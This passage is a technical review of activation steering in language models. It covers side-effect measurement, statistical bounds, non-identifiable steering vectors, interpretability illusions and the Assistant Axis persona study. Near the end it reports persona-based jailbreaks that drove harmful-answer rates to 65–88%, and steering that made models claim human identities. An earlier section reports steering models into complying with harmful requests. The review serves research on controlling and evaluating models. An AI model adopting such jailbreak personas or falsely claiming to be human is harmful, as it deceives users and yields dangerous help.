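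Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use KL divergence to make random controls fairer. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts, so the authors adjust the strength of each vector, real or random, until the KL divergence it causes on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11.

The scoring program can also produce an apparent side effect. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same model outputs raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%. A formal chatbot may state its final answer differently from a casual one, so someone should read a sample of the answers that the program marks wrong.

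### How good scores can hide damage

A bound on unwanted changes needs a separate margin for each metric, because gains can cancel losses in an average. If steering adds 3 points to knowledge and 3 to instruction following but takes 6 from reasoning, the average change is zero. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues plot an average of eleven side-effect scores in which improvements offset losses, and they found that weak steering did improve some scores. They also report that steering methods rank differently on different metrics. A composite score can still help to compare methods.

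The same thing happens within a single benchmark. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. If the 30 answers that the shop's chatbot lost were all about one product's return period, a fall of 1 point would hide a complete failure on that product. The shop should therefore report losses and gains separately, and set separate margins for the groups of questions it cares about most.

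Luo and colleagues examine the worst cases by sorting the effects on 128 test items and looking at the seventh-smallest, which is near the 5th percentile. In Qwen3-14B, steering against sycophancy raised the score by 4.23 on average, but the seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so at least seven items moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. They apply this method to the intended effect, but it would work equally well for side effects.

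For rare but serious failures, even a perfect test result gives a weak bound. If none of 300 answers is harmful, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/300, or 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 answers with no failures.

Leaving out incoherent answers can also hide damage caused by steering. If steering turns 100 of 1,000 answers into nonsense and the chatbot gets 810 of the other 900 right, its accuracy on readable answers is still 90%, but its accuracy on all questions has fallen to 81%. For accuracy, the simple solution is to count nonsense as wrong.

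The rate of harmful answers depends on whether incoherent answers are included in the total. In a replication by Drake and Eberstadt, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% of all answers. Their main results use the share of all answers, which is the cautious choice for showing that something causes misalignment, but less so for showing that misalignment stays below a bound, because incoherent answers then count as safe. To show that misalignment stays below a bound, the researcher should report both rates and set a separate margin for the share of incoherent answers.

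### When every metric has to pass

The shop can claim that every metric is within its margin only if every test passes, so each test can use the ordinary 5% level with no correction for multiple tests. Statisticians call this design an *intersection–union test*. Suppose steering damages the chatbot's reasoning by more than the margin. The shop will make a false claim only if the reasoning test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% limit. Adding tests of length or safety can't increase that risk, because the reasoning test still has to pass.

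Requiring every test to pass makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail. If each of eight independent tests has a 90% chance of passing, all eight pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A shop that adds metrics therefore needs more questions for each one. It can't drop a failed metric and keep the claim, because the 5% guarantee depends on all the original tests passing.

In a search for side effects, by contrast, any one of many results can count as a discovery, so the search needs a correction for multiple testing, such as the one Ong and colleagues applied to their 67 behaviours. But the correction makes side effects harder to report, so it would favour a researcher who treated the absence of reported side effects as proof of safety.

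### Choosing the strength under a bound

Researchers need to choose the steering strength, like the layer, using different questions from those in the final test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one strength for each method using their full English evaluation set, which may favour the chosen settings.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how often a bound still holds on new questions. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj built a difference-of-means vector and chose the layer based only on its effect on that behaviour. Steering in both directions gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

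Raj then set the largest acceptable loss at 1, 3 or 5 points. For each combination, Raj considered only strengths whose lower 95% limit stayed within the bound on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and chose the one with the greatest effect on the behaviour. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj tested these choices, unchanged, on new questions, where a setting had to shift the behaviour and again stay within the bound on all three benchmarks.

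| Largest loss allowed | Steered settings chosen | Settings that passed again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Every setting in the middle column had already met the capability bounds once, so the failures show how misleading a first result can be. With a 1-point bound, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, and nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks.

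Raj notes that some of those failures may reflect the limited number of test questions rather than real damage. With 1,500 questions and an assumed 5% of answers changing, the standard error is 0.58 points. A setting with no true loss would then pass a one-sided test with a 1-point margin on a single benchmark only about half the time.

Steering strengths chosen to stay within the 3-point bound on three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 settings. The other 42 can't count as safe, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the loss is within the bound.

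Multiple-choice tests also missed a failure that appeared only in free text. Raj compared answers to the same prompt with steering in each direction and without steering. In 12 of 288 such sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded those sets before a judge scored the rest, but a shop would have to count the unfinished answers as failures.

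### Methods that aim for small side effects

Raj limits side effects by choosing among ordinary steering strengths. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead change the way the activation moves. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in an activation's projections onto all features other than the target. Nobody has a complete list of those features, so they estimate the damage from activations on reference text:

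damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the reference text. By this measure, a change of a given size does more damage along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. The method, COAST, searches for the x with the least damage among activations that keep the original length and have a chosen projection onto the steering direction.

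The two-number example shows this if we ignore the condition on length. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the penalty be the squared change in the first number plus four times the squared change in the second. Adding 5v = (3, 4) raises the projection by 5, with a penalty of 3² + 4 × 4² = 73. Adding (5.77, 1.92) also raises the projection by 5, but the penalty is only about 48 because more of the change is in the first number.

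Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the search, which takes infinitely small steps from their chosen starting point, reaches the lowest possible damage. Damage is a geometric quantity, so this guarantee doesn't limit how many answers can change, and the lowest possible damage may still be large. To connect damage with behaviour, they steered Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths and found a correlation below −0.9 between damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But stronger steering tends to raise damage and lower accuracy, so many other measures of steering strength would probably correlate with accuracy too.

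They tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests. At equal rates of compliance, COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over simply adding the vector. Slerp is a closer comparison. It rotates the activation towards the steering direction without changing the activation's length, and it ignores Σ. The table gives averages over all steering strengths, in percent.

| Model | Harmful compliance: Slerp / COAST | Accuracy: Slerp / COAST |
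|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 / 52.13 | 65.95 / 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 / 54.76 | 60.10 / 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 / 6.93 | 71.41 / 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 / 19.48 | 71.88 / 72.17 |

The accuracy figures come from six benchmarks of 100 questions each. If 5% of answers differed between the methods, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, far more than any accuracy difference in the table. COAST may therefore beat plain addition mostly because it keeps the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does.

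Other methods learn from examples of the behaviour they should protect. *STR* (2026) replaces an MLP block with a substitute trained on examples of both the target behaviour and the protected behaviour. It also describes OPIUM, which optimises the steering vector so that later activations match those of a steered model on some prompts and those of a safer reference on others. Both methods require the researcher to list what needs protection. Lu and colleagues report that activation capping reduces harmful answers without degrading capabilities.

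Whatever the method, the steered model still needs to be tested on new questions, preferably alongside a model that is only prompted. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. No activation-steering method had a stronger target effect than their prompting baseline without also having a larger average side effect. The shop may therefore do better to tell its chatbot in the prompt to write formally.

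### What to report

For compressed models, Singh recommends declaring a margin, running the paired test, reporting changed answers beside the net change, comparing the sample size with the required one and releasing the result for every question. A steering study should add the details of the intervention and the way the researcher chose its strength. For the shop, the report might look like this (all numbers invented):

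| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | An 8-billion-parameter chat model, March 2026 version |
| Intervention | Formality vector at layer 16, all answer tokens, c = 0.2 |
| Choice of strength | Made on 500 other questions, then fixed |
| Accuracy (margin: −2 points) | 4,000 questions, about 3,100 required; 90% → 89%; 120 lost, 80 gained; limit −1.6; pass |
| Length (margin: ±20 words) | +12 words; 90% interval +9 to +15; pass |
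| Refusals of harmless requests (margin: +1 point) | 1,000 requests; 1.0% → 1.8%; 13 new refusals, 5 fewer; limit +1.5; fail |
| Incoherent answers | Counted as wrong; 0.3% without steering, 0.4% with it |
| Joint claim | Not established, because one metric failed |
| Data | Every question, both answers and both scores |

A bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths for Gemma-2-2B using English prompts, then tried the same settings in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference-of-means vectors had almost the same effect on the target as in English, at 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but fluency fell by 0.58 points, compared with 0.26 in English. A fluency bound measured with customers who write in English could therefore fail for those who write in Spanish.

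The result also applies only to the strengths tested. In Raj's study, stronger interventions tended to make the model worse at predicting ordinary text (a rank correlation of 0.82). If the shop raises c from 0.2 to 0.3 because customers still find the chatbot too casual, it has to measure the side effects again.

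## Does a successful intervention show that the model itself uses the feature?

Calling a vector the model's formality feature implies that when a polite customer gets a formal answer without any intervention, the answer is formal because the model's activation lay far along that vector. An intervention can succeed even if this is false. Other vectors may work equally well, or the intervention may produce formality by a route that the model never normally uses. A shop can still use the vector without knowing why it works, as long as it has measured the effects.

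### Many vectors with the same effect

In the earlier example where message length was confounded with formality, later layers used only the first of the two numbers. Adding (3, 4) to an activation therefore had the same effect as adding (3, 0) or (3, −10), although (3, 4) and (3, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.59. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which vector the experimenter had added.

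Venkatesh and Kurapath extend this argument to real models in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For weak steering, the effect on the logits is approximately

change in logits = αJv

where J, the *Jacobian*, lists how much each logit changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Such vectors make up the *null space* of J, and if it contains even one direction, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v.

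J may not have a null space. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in a typical model, but a column only for each entry of the activation, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries. A matrix with many more rows than columns can easily send every vector to a different result. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on a low *effective rank*, which means that most directions affect the logits very little. But a long enough vector can make a small effect large. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

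In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, and found no part of the residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. This is evidence against a large null space. Later components' responses to a vector could still cancel out, but they would have to do so on every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the effective rank from activations, not from J. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied noticeably, finding 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. (Their null-space percentages don't match these counts, since 57 of 4,096 dimensions would leave 98.6%, not the reported 94.3%.) The count measures how activations vary on ordinary prompts, not what would happen if someone pushed an activation in a direction along which it normally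 stays constant. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

Its main steering experiment covered five traits, including formality and politeness. It compared the trait scores of answers steered with v and answers steered with v plus a random perpendicular vector. Over ten random vectors, the difference averaged a Cohen's d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

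To interpret this, we would need to know how long v was and how much it changed the scores by itself. The random vectors had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect similar scores. The tables of trait scores also don't compare steering with v to no steering. If v had no effect, the two sets of answers would match anyway.

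A comparison with PCA suggests that some of the effects were small. For sentiment in Llama, the first principal component had a cosine similarity of −0.54 with v, yet the two vectors gave similar scores (d = 0.19). The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so PCA could just as easily have returned the opposite vector, which should have the opposite effect. It's more likely that neither vector moved sentiment much than that both moved it strongly in the same direction. In another test, which varied the prompt type, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but by its own threshold those vectors were not equivalent.

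A further experiment added perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the logits moved. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Across all traits and both models, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not move them at all.

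Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. This is expected geometrically, because replacing v removes one vector and adds another roughly perpendicular to it, so the two changes combine like the sides of a right triangle. For formality in Llama, this predicts a distance of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured distance was 137.

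A simpler argument supports their general conclusion and doesn't require J to have a null space. A formality score is a single number, and for weak steering it changes by α(g·v), where g contains the score's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. All vectors with the same g·v therefore have the same effect on the score. If activations have 4,096 entries, fixing g·v leaves 4,095 dimensions in which v can vary. So it isn't surprising that Braun's seven sets of prompts gave different vectors with similar performance, or that Drake and Eberstadt found only partly overlapping directions for misalignment.

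The shop can control formality with any of these vectors, so it can choose the one with the fewest side effects. But (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −10) can't all be *the* direction along which a model represents formality. A claim about representation needs evidence other than a formality score, because the score doesn't favour any one of them.

### A route that the model does not use

Makelov and colleagues describe a different failure, in which patching a direction changes the model's answer even though the model doesn't normally use the patched component.

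Suppose one MLP block in the shop's model computes two numbers. The first is −1 before casual answers and 1 before formal ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, but setting it to 1 would make the model answer formally. The signal that actually determines the style bypasses this block through the residual stream.

The experimenter now patches from a formal run, (1, 0), into a casual one, (−1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the two runs onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the casual run, which gives (0, 1), and the chatbot answers formally.

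| What the experimenter patches | New activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | Casual |
| The first number | (1, 0) | Casual |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | Casual |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Formal |

Only the diagonal patch works. It uses a difference in a number that doesn't affect the output (a *disconnected* direction) to change a number that normally stays constant (a *dormant* direction). Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the block carries the chatbot's formality.

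A difference of means would give (2, 0) instead of this diagonal, and adding that vector does nothing. The danger is greater with methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which look for any direction that changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and had to complete them with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. This block maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so this map, unlike J, is certain to have a null space, with at least 2,304 dimensions that have no effect on what follows.

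They used DAS to find one direction inside the block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
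| The same, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching it has an effect although patching the whole block has none, and most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. Everything the model has computed at a token position goes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there.

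### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. Their example, a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper, turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, the patch kept only 20% of its effect.

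That 20% depends on not rescaling the part of the direction that remains, which is shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as an ordinary subspace patch requires, the patch regains its full effect, but so does a patch along the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in this toy network, since rotating its hidden numbers swaps the roles of the directions.

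Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP block, because the patch changed only about 4% of answers in a task that GPT-2 usually gets right. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection by noting that several components may contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer alone. GPT-2 typically prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in logits, would reduce it to about 6 to 1, a real effect that leaves the answer unchanged.

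A second experiment in the original paper, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is weaker because it fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction might simply insert one memorised answer.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, patching in the MLP block changed 4% of answers, and patching in the residual stream changed 70%. They also expect similar directions to be common in MLP blocks, but regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the published version of the original paper.

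Researchers still disagree about what such a direction means. One could argue that the block contains two real signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many blocks and because random weights also gave such directions. Even if the two signals are real, one that always cancels would do little to support a claim about how a persona normally arises.

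### Activations that never occur naturally

The patched activation (0, 1) in the example never occurs in an ordinary run. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS, also produce activations that differ from natural ones. Even combining parts of two natural activations can do this. Suppose instead that natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

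A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For many claims, it is also harmless if the patch changes a number's size but not its sign, and the model's output depends only on the sign. Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They show with a small network that a plain difference of means can do this too. The network has three units, and it answers "A" if any of them is above zero. The third unit computes

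max(0, first + second − third − fourth)

from the four numbers in the activation, and it is 0 for every natural example. One "B" example has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Their sum is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0. The answer changes to "A", but through a unit that no natural "A" example uses. For the other "B" example, the same vector works through a unit that some "A" examples do use. One steering vector can therefore succeed by the right mechanism on one prompt and the wrong one on another.

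A departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, a context variable normally causes a third answer, "C", only when it exceeds 1. After the intervention, this threshold drops to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues reduced these departures by adding a term to the training of DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this worked without making the patches less accurate. But the added term can't rule out remaining hidden pathways, and they offer no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

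### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting their own hidden pathways in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Their tasks involved grammar and pronouns, not personas. A model had to choose between "are" and "is" after "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

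Each planted pathway responds to the projection of a later layer's input onto some direction u:

output = max(0, u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest projection on any of their prompts, so the pathway stayed inactive and the model's answers did not change. An intervention could still push the projection above b and activate the pathway. They then repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off. If an intervention that had succeeded before now failed, it had worked by the wrong mechanism.

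The experiment used four kinds of planted pathway. The first used new units, the second drove a single existing neuron, and the third spread its effect over 64 neurons. These three all pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of their values was unusual.

The experiments covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, mean differences at various strengths and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen first checked whether wrong-mechanism successes lay further from natural activations than genuine successes did. They scored each distance measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

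On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all four models and all four kinds of pathway, and they never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore often closer to natural activations than successes by the normal route, possibly because a small push could trigger a planted pathway while the normal route took a larger one. The result depends partly on how sensitive the researchers made the planted pathways, so natural ones might behave differently, but a small distance still doesn't prove that the mechanism was natural.

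Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range of values in ordinary runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while *clamping* every neuron to its range, so that a neuron outside the range moved to the nearest limit. The score is

(margin without clamping − margin with clamping) / typical natural margin

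with negative values set to zero. The margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. Suppose an intervention makes "are" lead "is" by 6, the lead falls to 1 with clamping, and the typical margin is 4 (invented numbers). The score is 5/4 = 1.25, so the decision depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range.

The table gives the range of AUROC over models, tasks and pathways.

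| Measure | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when individual neurons leave their natural range. The result for newly added units is almost circular, because their natural range is zero and clamping switches them off. The fourth kind of pathway is the more informative test, and clamping alone scored no better than 0.70 on it in the three larger models. Moving later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping helped in several cases, but this combined method scored 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen.

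DAS tended to find the planted pathways by itself. When Liu and Chen trained it on pronouns in models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes drew most of their decision margin from the planted pathways. A direction can therefore have high interchange accuracy because the search found a shortcut. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty hasn't been tried on larger models.

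### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, counting an intervention as suspicious if its score exceeded 1. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task.

The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the largest directions of natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the grammar task were suspicious with one main component excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. All the suspicious cases were at the last token. But in Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes was suspicious with one component excluded. So a search that succeeds without the obvious direction may have found either more of the genuine signal or a hidden pathway.

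The low rate for standard methods is reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of successes that used the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. The test also did not cover attention heads or any position except the last, and it left out every second MLP layer in the two largest models.

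Persona studies also involve longer answers and often stronger steering, so the rate of 0.8% can't serve as an estimate for persona vectors.

### A mapping that can fit any model

DAS only rotates activations before swapping some of the coordinates. Allowing curved mappings as well could help if a model doesn't represent a persona along straight directions, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it can also make the test meaningless.

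According to their theorem, a sufficiently flexible invertible mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
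- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if an activation contains all the information about the input, the mapping can compute the algorithm's answer from it and then produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The swaps succeed, but the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested models that could not solve the task. They used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the names task. With a flexible enough mapping, swaps gave the predicted answer almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights.

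These mappings had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training, so a test on new material can expose a mapping that has memorised its examples. The theorem doesn't cover rotations, and in the 410-million-parameter model they approached perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a rotation may add something that the model had not learned.

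The same concern applies to the trained controller in PersonaDose, because success is weaker evidence about the model when the intervention can adapt more to each input.

### Checks for a persona study

A persona study can directly test whether a model normally uses a direction v. The experimenter runs the model on a formal prompt and a casual prompt, then repeats the formal run, replacing only the activation's projection onto v with its value from the casual run. In an invented example, the average formality score is 80 for the formal prompts, 20 for the casual prompts, and 35 for the formal prompts after the replacement. The replacement removes 45 points of the 60-point difference, so 75% of the prompt's effect depended on the projection in this test.

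Like any subspace patch, this method tests the claim more directly than adding a large multiple of v does. It still requires prompts in which length and formality vary independently. A backup component may hide part of the effect, and a large drop could also come from a hidden pathway.

To look for such a pathway, the experimenter can patch the whole activation at the same place. If patching v changes the style but patching the whole activation does not, v may combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. This comparison works better in the residual stream, where fewer signals can bypass the patch. If v is inside an MLP block, the experimenter should also remove the part of v that does not affect the block's output and patch again.

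One can also check whether the model both writes to v and reads from it. In the names task, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream the relevant attention heads were most sensitive to. Its cosine similarity with the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the heads known to pass on the position of the repeated name wrote to the DAS direction. For formality, one could compare v with the direction that most strongly affects the model's preference for formal over casual answers, averaged over many pairs. One could then check which earlier components raise the projection onto v when the customer writes formally.

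When several vectors steer equally well, testing them on new prompts may reveal differences. The researcher can adjust the vectors' strengths until each has the same effect on formality, then compare how well projections onto each vector predict the formality of unsteered answers. In the earlier toy example, (0.6, 0.8) gave the short formal message a lower projection than the long casual one, while (1, 0) ranked them correctly. The report should also include the vectors' lengths and the unsteered scores, because without them readers can't tell whether two vectors with equal results changed formality at all.

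If the researcher found v by optimisation, they can repeat the whole search on a model with random weights to measure how much the search can achieve without any learned persona.

To adapt the clamping test, the researcher could collect naturally formal answers, record the range of each later neuron's activation at many positions in them, and clamp the neurons to those ranges while steering. If the answers became casual again, the vector was probably working through unusual activity, although the clamping itself might have damaged the text. To check for damage, the researcher could apply the same ranges to new, naturally formal answers, which should stay formal if the clamping is harmless.

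## Does holding a feature in place keep a model in character?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues try to keep a persona stable as well as change it, which most of the experiments described so far do not. They link the helpful assistant, the character a chat model plays by default, to one direction in activation space. They report that models behave less harmfully when an intervention keeps their activations from moving too far from the assistant's end of this direction.

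### How Lu and colleagues built the axis

The study covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and write five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 per role. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play.

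For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for answers with full and partial role-play, provided there were at least ten answers of that kind. One role could therefore contribute two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total. When the researchers ran PCA on these vectors, the first component in all three models had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and characters such as bard and ghost at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way into the range from the consultant end. On the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the way in from either end.

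The Assistant Axis itself is a simpler difference of means:

v = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the full role-play vectors

To represent the default assistant, the models answered the same questions with no system prompt or a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself". At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first component may represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, that component did not clearly identify the assistant.

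The axis compares one character with the average of several hundred others, so it may reflect any difference between role-play and ordinary answers, including a more theatrical style. It also leaves out most of what varies in a conversation, since all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations in ordinary chat answers.

### Pushing models along the axis

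To test whether the axis affects the persona, Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. In the role of an economist, Qwen said without steering that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

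The replacement persona depended on the model, so the far end of the axis doesn't correspond to one particular persona. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended toward nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally often. With stronger steering, the models often shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers to 1,100 such prompts were harmful, depending on the model. The same questions without the persona prompt produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering significantly reduced the jailbreak rates, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusals.

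### Conversations that moved the models

Lu and colleagues then looked for *persona drift*, in which a model moves away from its default persona during a conversation without a deliberate jailbreak. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model under test on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

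Projections stayed near the assistant's usual range in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations. They fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, for all three models and all three simulated users. Projections tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits, and low after emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice, or pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature.

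The projection might simply depend on the subject of the latest message, whereas "drift" suggests that the persona gradually moves and then stays where it has moved to. Lu and colleagues used a numerical representation of each user message to predict the projection of the next answer. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous answer.

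If each message pushed the persona a little further from its last position, the message should predict the change fairly well. If the projection only follows the latest message, the change is harder to predict, because it also depends on the message before. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5 (invented numbers). The message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

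R² for the change = (0.5² × 0.65) / (2 × 0.65 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.12

This is close to the reported 0.10, so a projection with no memory of its own could produce both results.

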